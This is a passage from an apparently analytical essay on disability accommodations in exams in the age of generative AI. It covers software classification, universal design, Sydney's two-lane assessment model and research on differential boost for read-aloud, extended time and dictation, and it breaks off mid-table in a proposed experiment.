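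Spelling help is easier to switch on or off. For students who type their answers in paper AP exams, the College Board requires schools to disable spell-check, grammar-check, word prediction, and cutting and pasting. Cutting and pasting has nothing to do with AI, and banning it presumably keeps typing close to handwriting. But the ban also takes away the simplest way for a student with ADHD to reorder paragraphs.

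Commercial spelling tools are harder to control because companies keep adding features to them. According to Trevs Magazine, Grammarly began as a proofreader, offered to rewrite a sentence's tone in 2022, and in March 2023 added a feature that drafts text. In March 2025 the UK's grant for disabled students stopped paying for general spelling and grammar software for most new recipients, on the grounds that free versions exist. A new student might therefore practise all year with a program that also rewrites sentences, then sit the exam with one that only corrects spelling.

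### Oxford's list of assistive software

To allow some programs and refuse others, an exam office needs to know what each one does. The University of Oxford's list of March 2026 has 38 entries, and gives each a class according to the AI it uses:

| Class | What the software does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Light (21 entries) | Converts or supports existing content without generative AI | Dragon, the text reader Read&Write, the screen reader JAWS |
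| AI-Medium (15) | Uses generative AI to restructure material the student provides | Most lecture note-takers; Ghotit, a spelling corrector for dyslexic writers |
| AI-Heavy (1) | Uses generative AI to produce new academic content | Scholarcy, which summarises articles |
| Light or Heavy, depending on the feature (1) | Corrects errors, or rewrites and drafts | Grammarly |

The list includes two AI-Light programs, Inspiration and MindView, that could help the student with ADHD who wants an outline. Both turn a diagram the student has drawn into an outline. The student decides how the fall in population relates to the wage controls by drawing a line between them, and the program only changes the layout. Writing Helper, an AI-Medium program, generates an outline from the assignment brief, so it can propose a structure before the student has thought of one. An exam could allow Inspiration and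 MindView and exclude Writing Helper.

An exam office shouldn't use the classes as a rule, though, because they describe how software works rather than what an exam measures. If the office allowed only AI-Light programs, it would refuse Ghotit, which corrects severe misspellings that ordinary checkers miss, even in a history exam with no marks for spelling. It would also accept Read&Write's grammar checker in an exam that tests grammar. The classes aren't quite consistent either. Scholarcy and Lernabl both summarise articles the student supplies, but one is classed as Heavy and the other as Medium.

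### Locked exam software

Universities often run computer exams in a locked browser, which stops the student from opening anything else. This is awkward for assistive technology, because a screen reader has to read everything on the screen and a dictation program has to type into the answer box, which is the same access that cheating software needs.

The College Board has tested its app with common assistive programs. Students can use approved screen readers such as JAWS and NVDA, and dictation software such as Dragon, with the same commands they would use in an ordinary browser. The College Board warns that web-based tools and browser extensions won't work. Students who dictate can also select multiple-choice answers by voice on a Windows or Mac computer, but not on a Chromebook, so they should try a practice test first.

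Universities that buy a locked browser have less control. *Speech-to-text software for assessments*, from the University of Victoria in Canada, tells instructors that Respondus LockDown Browser blocks some dictation programs, so they may have to disable the browser for a student who uses one or set a different exam. The university also suggests a human scribe, a portable recorder or, in some cases, the student's own computer. Most of these options require a person to watch the student in place of the software, so the exam with the most technical protection can end up needing the most staff, a smaller version of Luedeman's dilemma.

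In its November letter, Ofqual told exam boards that AI-enabled wearable devices are an increasing threat to exam security, and that it expects the boards to have invigilators trained by summer 2027. Many modern hearing aids connect to a phone, so the training will also have to cover devices that some candidates need.

### Phrase prediction

Some software is hard to classify as permitted or prohibited even when everyone knows what it does. Lightkey predicts words and phrases as a student types, and the student can accept a suggestion instead of typing it out. The University of Oxford lists it for people with chronic pain, motor impairments, ADHD or dyslexia, and classes it as AI-Light because it doesn't use generative AI. JCQ bans predictive text in foreign-language exams, and the College Board has schools switch off word prediction in paper AP exams. The University of Chicago Law School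 requires students to produce every word of an exam answer themselves, and it's debatable whether accepting a suggested phrase counts as producing it.

The technology doesn't determine where typing help becomes composition. A chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting a small piece of text and adding it. JCQ describes chatbots as generating responses that are statistically likely to be appropriate, which is also a fair description of a phrase predictor. The main difference is how much text the software offers before the student makes another decision, and no particular number of words marks the boundary.

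The same predictive-text suggestion can be an accommodation for one student and replace another's own work. A spellchecker corrects a word the student has already chosen, but predictive text suggests words before the student has typed them. If someone types "the Peasants' Rev" and the software suggests "Revolt", it saves a few keystrokes. If someone types "Serfdom declined because" and it suggests "labour became scarce", it may supply the main point of the essay. That suggestion would spare a student with cerebral palsy who already had those words in mind about twenty painful keystrokes, and it would give a reason to a student who had no idea how to finish the sentence, yet their exam scripts would be identical.

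An exam office could compromise by allowing the software to complete a word the student has begun, but not to suggest the next one. This would suit most history exams, but not a French exam, where word endings often mark the grammar. The students who need prediction most, such as those who select letters with an eye tracker, would benefit least.

If the office allows phrase suggestions for such a student, it must also decide which copy of the program they may use. Lightkey learns from its user's writing, so a copy the student has used for a term to take notes on serfdom might suggest phrases from those notes during a closed-book exam. A fresh copy would be safer but would save the student fewer keystrokes.

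## The view that assessments should be redesigned so that fewer students need exceptions

When an exam office has to decide which copy of a phrase predictor one candidate may use, it is repairing an exam designed without that candidate in mind. Supporters of redesign want to remove barriers for the whole class from the start, so that fewer students have to register a disability, gather evidence and wait for a letter. HEPI's *Beyond reasonable adjustments* reports that international students, mature students and carers describe problems similar to those of neurodivergent students, which suggests that the design of the assessments is often at fault.

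### Universal design in teaching and in tests

The idea began in architecture. Ron Mace, an architect who used a wheelchair, argued that buildings should work for most people without special adaptation. A wheelchair user and an old woman who can't climb stairs can both use a level entrance, and neither has to ask for special access. Mace doubted that anything could work for everyone, but he thought "universal design" described the goal.

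The Center for Assessment's *A New Framework for Universal Design of Assessment Systems* traces two offshoots of universal design in schools, one for teaching and one for tests. CAST, an American non-profit, developed the teaching offshoot, universal design for learning (UDL), at first to make classroom technology accessible. CAST's *The Universal Design for Learning Guidelines* (version 3.0, 2024) groups its advice to teachers under three headings: engagement, representation (how students take in material), and action and expression (how they show what they know). A history teacher who follows it might provide the set articles as text and audio, and let students answer in writing or in speech. CAST also wants students to develop agency. In the summary in California Community Colleges' *The CAST UDL Guidelines*, this includes using the available tools to support their own learning, and many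 students would describe their chatbot as such a tool.

NCEO, which advises American states on testing, adapted universal design for tests. In *Universal Design Applied to Large Scale Assessments*, Thompson, Johnstone and Thurlow (2002) define it as designing a test from the beginning so that the widest possible range of students can take it and the scores support valid conclusions about all of them. They list seven elements: a test population that includes everyone, precisely defined constructs, accessible and unbiased questions, compatibility with accommodations, simple instructions, readable language and legible print.

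The second element is that the questions must still cover the same content at the same depth and cognitive complexity, and the developer removes only irrelevant barriers. Many of the changes are small. A test shouldn't tell students to circle a letter in one section and cross it out in the next. Decorative pictures and diagonal text make a Braille edition harder to produce, so the developer leaves them out. Developers should also try out the questions on every kind of student who will sit the test, including those with disabilities and those still learning English.

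The two versions can conflict. Thompson and colleagues quote an early definition of UDL, under which teaching should work for students who differ widely in their ability to read, write, organise and remember, among other things. A teacher can therefore treat trouble with organising as a barrier and design around it, but a test developer can do so only if the test isn't meant to measure organising. Giving the whole class a chatbot's outline of the causes of serfdom's decline, for example, might work well for teaching the topic but not for assessing it.

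Some experimental evidence suggests that redesigned tests help. Johnstone (2003), in *Improving Validity of Large-Scale Tests*, gave 231 sixth-graders from underperforming American schools two versions of a large-scale test in random order. Both measured the same constructs, but one had features of universal design, and the pupils scored significantly higher on it. Each pupil took both versions, so differences between pupils can't explain the gap. However, pupils in stronger schools might gain less, and the result doesn't show that the higher scores were more accurate. Research on universal design for learning (UDL) in lessons can't settle whether redesigned tests are more accurate, because pupils may learn more from a well-designed lesson regardless of what the test afterwards measures.

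### Three tiers of support in American state tests

American states adopted part of this approach in the 2010s, as many of them moved their tests onto computers. NCEO's *Avoiding Unintended Consequences of Improved Accessibility of State Tests* (2024) describes the result. The names vary and some states have a fourth tier, but most systems look like this:

- Universal features are available to every student.
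- Designated features are available to any student for whom an adult or a team has identified a need.
- Accommodations are available only to students with disabilities and, in many states, English learners.

States have moved many supports down from the third tier. If a state made dictation in mathematics a universal feature, a pupil with dysgraphia could use it without paperwork, and so could a pupil who dislikes typing.

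NCEO supports the change but found that it can harm the pupils it was meant to help. Once a support leaves the accommodations tier, a state or district may drop it from the form for pupils' special-education plans (IEPs). If nobody records that a pupil needs a designated feature, it might not be switched on for them, and teachers might not provide it in lessons. The missing record can also cause problems at university, where a text reader is again an accommodation. If the dyslexic history student had used one in every state test as a feature open to all, and no plan mentioned it, the student would arrive with no record of having needed it. The simplest remedy is to keep recording the need in the plan even when everyone has the tool.

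The shift has also made the data harder to interpret. States must report how many pupils with disabilities have accommodations, and a state that opens its supports to everyone can appear to have become less accessible. NCEO tracked sixth-grade mathematics tests in 19 states over ten years and found that the percentage of these pupils with accommodations fell in four. States with large declines explained that they had moved supports to another tier. Differences in reporting may also explain part of the wide variation between states, because the figures don't show which states also counted the lower tiers.

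Some officials would go further. *What Does Meaningful Accessibility Really Mean?* (Quanbeck, Hinkle and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2023 forum in New Orleans where four state officials described their ideal system. Tracy Gooley of Utah would drop the idea of accommodations and let every pupil use any tool that doesn't invalidate the construct. Iris Jacobson of Wisconsin would abolish the tiers. Opening a tool to everyone doesn't help much if pupils haven't practised with it, and Jacobson noted that the tools in the testing software often differ from those pupils use in class, so pupils have to learn new software during the test.

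### The two lanes at the University of Sydney

The University of Sydney has redesigned its assessments around generative AI, sorting them into two "lanes" since the second semester of 2025. Its *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence* sets out the rules. Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and students can't use AI in them unless the unit coordinator has given permission. Open assessments are unsupervised. Students may use AI in them if they acknowledge it, and the coordinator can't forbid AI use.

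The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* justifies the second rule by arguing that an unenforceable restriction makes the results less valid. The university therefore rejects "traffic light" schemes, which permit AI for some purposes and not for others. A lecturer there couldn't set the history essay as homework and let students use a chatbot to correct spelling but not to write an outline. A disability coordinator's letter with the same terms would also have no effect, because every student could already use the chatbot for both.

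The approach depends on keeping secure assessments rare. In 2024, students at the University of Sydney made more than 2.2 million submissions, and the university ran about 1,900 exams. Its latest plan, *Education in the age of AI* (2026), proposes concentrating secure assessments at a few progression points in each degree and at graduation. The rest of the coursework can then serve mainly for practice and feedback.

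In the open lane the dyslexic student can use a text reader, dictation and a chatbot without asking anyone. Sydney wants open assessments to follow universal design wherever possible, so that fewer students need further adjustments, and it has automated short extensions for written work. To get adjustments in the secure lane, the student follows the ordinary process of registering with the disability service and getting a plan that tells staff which adjustments to make. According to *Disability rights and support*, a guide from Sydney's postgraduate association, SUPRA, the plan leaves out the diagnosis. A student who wants to use a chatbot in a secure exam still has to persuade somebody that it wouldn't replace the skill being tested.

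Morgan, who wants universities to accept some AI use as a reasonable adjustment, presents the two lanes as a better model than a rush back to closed-book exams. An Australian educator disagrees in themindfile's *The off-ramp*. The educator argues that only the secure lane counts as proof that a student has earned a degree, and that it consists largely of timed performance in front of an observer, which is hard on students with dyslexia, ADHD, motor impairments or anxiety. These students must disclose and prove a disability to get adjustments, and many don't because of the stigma and paperwork. The University of Melbourne will require secure assessment for at least half of every subject.

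A reader replied under the essay that secure assessments can allow several attempts and alternative formats, and don't have to take place in an exam hall. That's true, and Sydney suggests yearly supervised tasks with practice, repeat attempts and adjustments. But a two-lane system doesn't guarantee any of this. The educator's objection is strong at a university that secures half of every subject in timed exams, and weaker at one that secures a handful of tasks and lets students retake them. Even there, each secure assessment matters more because there are fewer of them, so a badly handled adjustment does more damage.

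Universities can apply universal design to the secure lane too. ADCET's *Rethinking Examinations in the Age of AI* describes how the University of New England, also in Australia, has dropped fixed times and venues for its exams. A student whose medication wears off by mid-afternoon can sit the exam in the morning without explaining why.

### The history essay redesigned

Sydney's list of secure assessments in the University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* includes a live question-and-answer session after a student hands in a piece of work. The student can make the work with AI in the open lane, and the session then confirms that the student has the knowledge behind it. A lecturer could redesign the essay on serfdom in the same way:

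1. The assignment states the construct: making a claim about why serfdom declined, supporting it from six set sources, and answering the best evidence against it.
2. Every student chooses between a 2,000-word essay and a twelve-minute recorded talk. Markers use the same criteria for both and give no marks for spelling or delivery.
3. Students may use any software and must acknowledge AI.
4. Each student then has a ten-minute conversation with a tutor, in person, with the finished work and their notes on the table.

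In the conversation, the tutor picks two or three claims from the work. If the student wrote that lords leased out their land because they couldn't hold on to workers, the tutor might ask which source supports this and how a historian who thought the revolt of 1381 mattered more would reply. The mark stands if the student can explain the argument.

Most of the requests that the old essay produced go away:

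| Request under the old essay | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Text reader, dictation or spelling correction | Open to the whole class |
| A talk instead of an essay | Open to the whole class |
| A chatbot's outline | Open to the whole class, but the student has to explain the reasoning |
| A few more days to read | No request needed if short extensions are automatic |
| Several more weeks after an illness | Still an individual request |
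| A Braille copy of a source | Still an individual request |

The classmate with the Polish notes benefits as well, without needing any legal right to an adjustment.

Oral exams create requests for exceptions that essays did not. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that universities replacing essays with oral exams will penalise students who stammer if they mark fluency rather than understanding. A student with social anxiety may be unable to speak, as Natasha Abrahart was. A deaf student may need an interpreter booked. An autistic student may need longer to work out what an open-ended question means, and a student with ADHD may forget the second half of the question.

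Redesign can remove some of these problems. The tutor could give every student the questions on paper, with ten minutes to prepare in a supervised room, and book a longer slot than most people need. The student with ADHD could then reread the question, and the student who stammers would have more time to answer. A student who can't speak to the tutor could type the answers in the same room. Sending the questions a day early or holding the assessment by video call would work less well, because students could have a chatbot write their answers. Sydney classes online oral assessments as unsecured for this reason. A student who can't travel would therefore need a supervisor to come to them.

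Any adjustments that students still need take time to arrange. The University of British Columbia advises lecturers to announce the form of assessment early and to talk to students about their options near the start of the semester. At fifteen minutes per student, these conversations would take staff a little over six hours for a class of 25 and fifty hours for a course of 200.

The design would also satisfy only one of the two history lecturers who disagree about outlines. The lecturer who cares whether students understand why serfdom declined should be satisfied, because a student who can defend the argument understands it, even if a chatbot first put the points in order. The other lecturer, who thinks a history degree mainly teaches students to put a case in order, would not be, because a student can learn to defend an order that somebody else devised. That lecturer would need to watch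 students plan, perhaps by giving them an hour in class to arrange the evidence without AI. Sydney similarly suggests that humanities courses back up a longer piece of writing with a series of short supervised tasks and an oral. But the student with ADHD who wanted the chatbot's outline would then ask for it in the planning session, where it would replace the skill being assessed.

### Higher marks, unequal formats and remaining exceptions

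If everyone in the class gets dictation, everyone's marks may rise, say from an average of 58 to 61. Perhaps typing was slowing down the whole class, in which case the new marks are more accurate for everybody. Thompson and colleagues point out that students without special needs are just as likely to struggle with a needlessly confusing test. Alternatively, students may talk for longer than they type, and markers may reward length. Researchers can't tell from the average which explanation is right, so they also ask whether students with the relevant disability gain more than the rest (the differential boost).

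Whether the rise matters depends on what the marks are for. If the university only checks whether each student has reached a fixed standard, as Sydney proposes to do at graduation, a real improvement by all students is welcome. If it ranks students, a tool that helps everyone equally leaves the dyslexic student as far behind as before. A chatbot open to all could even widen the gap if students who already write well benefit more. Some students may therefore still need extra individual help.

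Marks are harder to compare when students can choose the format. Developers of a state test can keep the questions the same for everyone, change the layout and wording, and try both versions on hundreds of pupils. A lecturer with eighteen essays and seven talks has no such data. A talk lets a student use tone and emphasis, while an essay makes it easier to handle six sources with precision, so a 68 for one may not mean the same as a 68 for the other. Students may also choose badly, such as by picking the talk because it looks like less work. Everyone in the redesigned course has the same kind of conversation, which helps with comparison. If the seven students who gave talks scored ten marks higher on average but explained their arguments no better, the lecturer should suspect the format, though with so few students the difference might still be chance.

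Proponents of universal design generally accept that some students will still need individual arrangements. Thompson and colleagues expect this, and want tests that make accommodations easier to provide. The University of Bath also plans for it in its rules, which set out three levels: changes made in advance for everyone, individual adjustments and exceptional adjustments. Bath has its own two-lane approach as well, and in its guidance it asks lecturers who want to encourage students to work without AI to consider whether this could harm those who rely on it for access.

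At the New Orleans forum, Sharon Prestridge of Mississippi's education department described a case that no redesign of the layout would solve. A student had recently lost vision and hadn't yet learned Braille. Students in Mississippi had to pass four state tests to graduate, and the rules didn't allow anyone to read the passages in the English test aloud. The underlying question is how to define reading comprehension. Two decades earlier, Thompson and colleagues had noted that some people define it as making meaning from written text and others as understanding a passage however the student takes it in. The second definition could allow every pupil in the state to use a text reader, while under the first, this student can't show any reading comprehension until they have learned Braille.

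## Whether accommodations help only the students they are meant for

An accommodation removes a barrier that only some pupils face, so it should help those pupils a good deal and the others hardly at all. If Mississippi let every pupil hear the passages in its English test, the average score would probably rise, and the state would need to know whose scores had risen. Researchers have two ways to check whether an accommodation mainly helps the pupils it is meant for, and they also use them for pupils still learning English.

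The stricter check is the interaction hypothesis. Bolt and Thurlow (2006), in *Item-level Effects of the Read-aloud Accommodation for Students with Reading Disabilities*, attribute it to Phillips, who argued in 1994 that a valid accommodation should improve the scores of students with disabilities and have no effect on anyone else's. If everyone gains, they explain, it might be unfair to give the help only to some. Differential boost is more lenient, because the other students may gain too, as long as they gain less:

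Differential boost = gain of students with the disability − gain of students without it

Suppose students with dyslexia average 50 on a history exam when they read it themselves and 58 when software reads it to them, while their classmates average 62 and 65. The students with dyslexia gain 8 points and their classmates gain 3, so the differential boost is 5. The text reader does not satisfy the interaction hypothesis, which requires that the classmates gain nothing. If the classmates had gone from 62 to 70, the differential boost would be zero and the text reader would meet neither criterion.

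Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that they can compare tests marked on different scales. If the marks on a course have a standard deviation of 10, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations is five marks.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) combined the results of 19 studies of tests read aloud, and *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) combined those of 34 studies of accommodations of all kinds. *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025), a review about the main US national test, summarises both, along with a 2012 analysis by Gregg and Nelson of extended time for students with learning disabilities. The table also includes a study of 625 middle and high school students, 388 of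 them with learning disabilities, who took two equivalent maths tests, one read aloud.

| Accommodation | Gain, students with disabilities | Gain, other students | Differential boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud, reading tests (Buzick and Stone) | 0.56 | Smaller, but above zero | Above zero |
| Reading aloud, maths tests (Buzick and Stone) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Reading aloud, maths test (625 older pupils) | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.24 |
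| Extended time, various tests (Gregg and Nelson) | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| All kinds together (Vanchu-Orosco) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Students without disabilities gained in every row, so none of these accommodations meets a strict reading of the interaction hypothesis, though three of the five rows show a clear differential boost. By contrast, according to Tindal, a 1999 meta-analysis of 30 studies by Chiu and Pearson found that students in general education benefited more than those receiving special education.

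### Reading aloud

The results for reading aloud are awkward for the testing specialists because the gain is largest on reading tests, where hearing the text is most likely to supply the skill being tested. On maths tests, where a reader is an uncontroversial accommodation, pupils with disabilities gain the equivalent of little more than one mark on a course with a standard deviation of 10, and Buzick and Stone found no evidence that they gain more than other pupils.

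One reason may be that many maths questions contain little to read. Bolt and Thurlow therefore looked at individual questions in three years of state test results for pupils with reading disabilities. In fourth grade (ages nine to ten), reading aloud helped on questions that combined easy maths with difficult wording. In eighth grade the effect was only marginally significant. Bolt and Thurlow also cite an experiment by Fuchs and colleagues in which pupils with disabilities gained more than their classmates on word problems but not on other kinds of question. If only six questions in thirty are hard to read, reading aloud can help as intended on those six and still barely change the total score.

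The effect of reading a test aloud can also depend on whether a person or a machine reads it. Li's 2014 analysis of 23 studies, which Tindal summarises, found that pupils with and without disabilities both gained on reading tests with either kind of reader. In maths, both groups gained when a person read, but with a computer or a recording the effect was small for pupils with disabilities and near zero for the rest. Li pointed out that no one can fully standardise how a person reads a test aloud. This gives some support to the British exam boards' rule against human readers in papers that test reading, but computer readers also raised scores on reading tests, so they aren't neutral either.

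The extra benefit for pupils with disabilities seems to shrink as they get older. Samuels (2010), in *Special Education*, reports a study by Randall and Engelhard of 945 pupils in third and fourth grade and 995 in sixth and seventh. In fourth grade, but not in seventh, reading the test aloud helped pupils with disabilities more than it helped other pupils. Randall and Engelhard also tried a "resource guide" with information for answering the questions, and the scores of pupils with disabilities fell. They suspected that the guide distracted pupils and gave them more to read.

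Education Week's *NAEP Provides Vehicle for Study of Read-Aloud Option* (2014) describes a similar pattern in work by Jamal Abedi of the University of California, Davis. Fourth-graders benefited more than eighth-graders, and pupils with disabilities and English learners gained more than other pupils. Among eighth-graders with disabilities, scores rose by 1.9 points when they heard everything except the reading passages. When they heard the passages too, the gain wasn't statistically significant. Leaving the passages out is a sensible compromise in a reading test, since pupils still have to read the passages themselves.

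The study of 625 older pupils is the most troubling for anyone who relies on differential boost, because pupils without learning disabilities gained more than twice as much as those with them. Pooling this result with earlier ones showed the same pattern in secondary schools generally, but in elementary schools pupils with learning disabilities gained more. Bolt and Thurlow offer a possible explanation. Reading a question about ratios aloud can help a pupil understand it, but it can't raise the score of a pupil who never learned ratios, perhaps because nobody read them the textbook. By secondary school, more pupils with learning disabilities may be in that position.

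Comparing pupils who happened to have a reader with pupils who didn't gives even less reliable answers. Tindal describes a 2015 study by Ricci in which fourth-graders in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut who had the questions read aloud scored 0.46 to 1.02 standard deviations lower than those who did not. Readers are very unlikely to have done that much harm, since schools give them to pupils who struggle to read. When Tam matched similar pupils in a 2020 study, those with a reader did better.

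### Text-to-speech software

The dyslexic history student uses text-to-speech. *Does Use of Text-to-Speech and Related Read-Aloud Tools Improve Reading Comprehension* (Wood, Moxley and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies of students with reading disabilities. The tools, which also included human and recorded voices, improved comprehension by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.56). This is good evidence that the tools help the students they are meant for, but it can't show a differential boost because the average covers only students with reading disabilities.

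*Improving Reading Comprehension Using Digital Text* (Berkeley, Kurz and colleagues, 2015) reached a less favourable result from 27 studies with 16,513 participants. Basic access features, such as text-to-speech, had an average effect of −0.03, with individual results from −0.49 to 1.18. Teaching features, such as definitions, questions and prompts to use a reading strategy, had an effect of 0.51. The results were similar for students with and without disabilities.

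The two averages conflict less than they seem to. Of the 27 studies in Berkeley and colleagues' analysis, only ten included students with learning disabilities and only ten tested basic access, a category that also covered simplified text and ordinary text on a screen. If most students can already read the words, hearing them adds nothing, so the average should be near zero. Still, if the interaction hypothesis held for text-to-speech, basic access should have helped the students with disabilities more than the others, and Berkeley and colleagues found no such difference.

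The differential boost can be negative. *The effect of audio-support on strategy, time, and performance on reading comprehension* compared secondary school students with and without dyslexia as they worked on texts with and without audio. On open-ended questions, scored from 0 to 1, the average for students without dyslexia rose from 0.56 to 0.73 with audio, while the average for those with dyslexia went from 0.56 to 0.55. The differential boost is therefore −0.18, although with 16 students in each group that could easily be chance. On the other two kinds of assignment, nearly all the averages were already around 0.9, which left little room for improvement.

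*Universal by Design* (Ogut, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample, about 28,000 eighth-graders who took a portion of the national maths test in 2017. The test software offered text-to-speech to everyone and recorded who used it. Pupils with disabilities who used it did no better overall than those who didn't. Other pupils who used it were slightly less likely to answer correctly, by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points in two of the three statistical models. Ogut and colleagues suggest that text-to-speech may distract pupils who don't need it. Pupils may instead turn it on when a question has already confused them, which the models can't rule out.

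### Extended time

According to NCEO's *Extended Time*, students with disabilities typically get one and a half to two times the standard allowance. Extra time raises scores for students with and without learning disabilities. Those with learning disabilities gain more but still scored below their classmates. Gregg and Nelson's average effects, 0.90 for students with learning disabilities and 0.66 for their classmates, are the largest in the table for either group. These averages come from only nine studies, of which three reported how they had decided who had a learning disability. In Vanchu-Orosco's meta-analysis, changes to timing had the largest effect, 0.47, among the kinds of accommodation with enough data.

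Recent studies of American pupils look at whether those given extended time use it. In the 2017 maths test, these pupils had up to 90 minutes for a part that others had to finish in 30. Ogut and colleagues found that only about a third of the entitled pupils spent more than 30 minutes. Those who did were 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points more likely to get a question right than those who didn't. But pupils who choose to keep working for an hour probably differ from those who stop after twenty minutes in ways that adjusting for family background and school won't capture.

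Two other findings suggest that the extra minutes explain only part of the difference:

- *Researchers have important roles in the extended time accommodations process* reports that most pupils with extended time in fourth and eighth grade used none of it, and that most of those who did gained no further points during the extra period.
- Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* reports that extended time helped pupils who already worked carefully and steadily, but not those who rushed or lost focus. That description will fit some students with ADHD.

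Extra time might also help by making pupils feel less rushed during the ordinary thirty minutes. NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations*, which reviews studies published in 2024, describes Wei and Zhang's study of 1,530 eighth-graders with learning disabilities. Pupils who had been promised extra time reported less time pressure whether or not they used it. Those who used it scored higher than pupils who hadn't been promised it, and those who left it unused scored lower. Reduced pressure alone therefore didn't raise scores, unless the pupils who left the extra time unused were weaker to begin with.

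### Dictation and scribes

Researchers have measured the effect of dictation and scribes far less often. Vanchu-Orosco found 119 effects to pool, but only three concerned how students give their answers, the category that includes scribes, and three were too few to average. None of the 13 studies in NCEO's review tested a scribe or dictation software. Most states still list both as accommodations on English tests, so they must have relied mostly on reasoning about what the test measures. That may be why they disagree so much about dyslexia.

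Dictation is also harder to study. Students can listen to a question without training, but composing aloud takes practice. An experiment that gives dictation software to students who use it every day and to classmates who have never tried it will probably find a large differential boost, partly because the classmates are inexperienced. A fair comparison would train everyone first.

New evidence is arriving slowly. Of the 13 studies in NCEO's review, six compared scores, and three of those included students without disabilities. Eight of the 13 had fewer than 50 participants. In one, Hubbell tested seven third- and fourth-graders who had trouble turning print into words. Hearing the text read aloud did not significantly improve understanding for any of them, but hearing it with vocabulary help did for two. NCEO notes that from 2019 to 2021 researchers mainly compared scores, but now they mostly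 study how schools carry out accommodations and what people think of them.

### When everyone gains

If an accommodation raises every student's score, the help may have done part of the assessed work, or the test may have contained a barrier for the whole class, such as slow typing. Sireci, Scarpati and Li, who reviewed 28 studies in 2005, favoured the second explanation. In a passage quoted by Tindal, they argue that higher scores among general education students don't make an accommodation unfair and could mean that standard test conditions are "too stringent for all students".

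If an extra hour on a two-hour exam raises everyone's mark by six points, the meaning of that gain depends on what the exam is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure knowledge of the fourteenth century, two hours was too short, and the department should lengthen the exam. If it is supposed to measure how quickly a trainee interpreter can translate, the extra hour undermines the test.

Phillips's worry about fairness is therefore separate from whether the help distorts a score. A text reader that helps everyone in a biology exam is still legitimate, because the exam tests biology, not reading. But if everyone would benefit, it is harder to justify letting only some students use it. The natural remedy is to let the whole class use it, as supporters of universal design propose.

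Differential boost can also mislead in both directions. Bolt and Thurlow list several reasons a useful accommodation might show no boost. The students may not have learned the material, they may be unused to the help, or the average may hide a few who benefit greatly among many who don't. "Students with disabilities" is a broad group, and a pupil with a hearing impairment has no reason to gain from a text reader.

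An accommodation can also seem to help students with disabilities more than their classmates only because the two groups started with different scores. If the classmates already score 95%, they have almost no room to gain, and any help will seem to favour the students with disabilities. Low scorers may also gain more simply because they started lower. Tindal recalls an earlier review in which he and Ketterlin-Geller argued that the effect of an accommodation depends on the test questions and on students' skills, not on their disability.

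Researchers can check for some of these problems by comparing results on individual questions. If having a test read aloud removes a reading barrier, the gains should come on the wordy questions, as they did for Bolt and Thurlow's fourth-graders. Researchers can also check whether each question is equally hard for students of the same overall ability who did and did not use an accommodation. In a study that NCEO summarises, Witmer and Marinho did this for a 15-question part of the 2017 maths test, comparing students with disabilities who had used extended time with students without disabilities. Only one question slightly favoured the students with extra time. This is reassuring evidence that the scores mean the same thing for both groups, and the method doesn't depend on showing that extra time raised scores.

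### What the two checks would show for generative AI

A chatbot that writes the whole essay could pass the differential boost check easily. Suppose students with dyslexia average 52 on their own, their classmates average 60, and every student then submits an essay by a chatbot that earns 68. The gains are 16 and 8, and the boost is 8 marks, larger than for the text reader in the earlier example. This is true in general. If *A* is the chatbot's mark, *D* the usual average for students with the disability and *N* the average for the others, then

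(*A* − *D*) − (*A* − *N*) = *N* − *D*

When the tool does all the work, the extra gain for the students it is meant to help equals the earlier gap between their scores and their classmates'. The chatbot's essay fails the stricter check, the interaction hypothesis, only if the classmates gain as well. If the classmates had already averaged 68, the same score as the chatbot's essay, they would have gained nothing, and the essay would have passed that check too.

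In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) asked 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 to solve a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. Participants with more education outperformed the others by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it. If one treats less education as the "disability", the differential boost (the extra gain for the less educated group) is 0.409, well above the 0.24 for extended time. Participants were not selected for having a disability, which suggests that AI can produce a large differential boost without removing the effect of a disability.

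The older research suggests that other uses of a chatbot would not help students with disabilities more than other students. A chatbot that explains a difficult passage or asks the reader questions resembles the teaching features in Berkeley and colleagues' analysis, which helped both groups about equally. Equal benefit wouldn't make the explanations illegitimate, but it would weaken the case for reserving them for students with a disability letter.

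As of December 2026, no known controlled experiment has compared how much generative AI raises the marks of students with and without a disability. The closest studies address other questions. *Artificial intelligence as a real game to enlighten science education* (2026) describes a project that tested disabled students in rural New Mexico before and after eight weeks of lessons with AI. Those tests measured the effect of teaching, not of help during an assessment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to write a supervised essay with or without AI. Their design would suit the missing experiment, but they studied how much the students learned.

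### The missing experiment

A useful experiment on the history essay would recruit first-years with dyslexia and first-years without it, and have each of them write four short essays on comparable topics in a supervised room. Every student would write one essay under each of these conditions, in random order:

1. No tools beyond a plain word processor.
2. A text reader and dictation software.
3. A chatbot that may only reorder and reword what the student has already dictated.
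4. A chatbot without restrictions.

Everyone would practise with the tools beforehand. Markers who don't know which condition produced an essay would give separate marks for evidence, argument and prose, so the researchers could see where any gain came from. If only the marks for prose rose, that would suggest the tool had helped with expression. A rise in the marks for argument would be harder to interpret, because clearer prose also makes an argument easier to follow.

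The experiment also needs a measure of historical understanding that no tool has touched. Each student could discuss a fifth topic with a historian, without notes or software, or type the answers if speaking is a barrier. The researchers would then check how closely the essay marks agreed with the marks for the discussion:

| Measure | If the tool removes a barrier | If the tool does the assessed work |
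|---|---|---|
| Differential boost | Positive | Positive if the students with dyslexia started lower |
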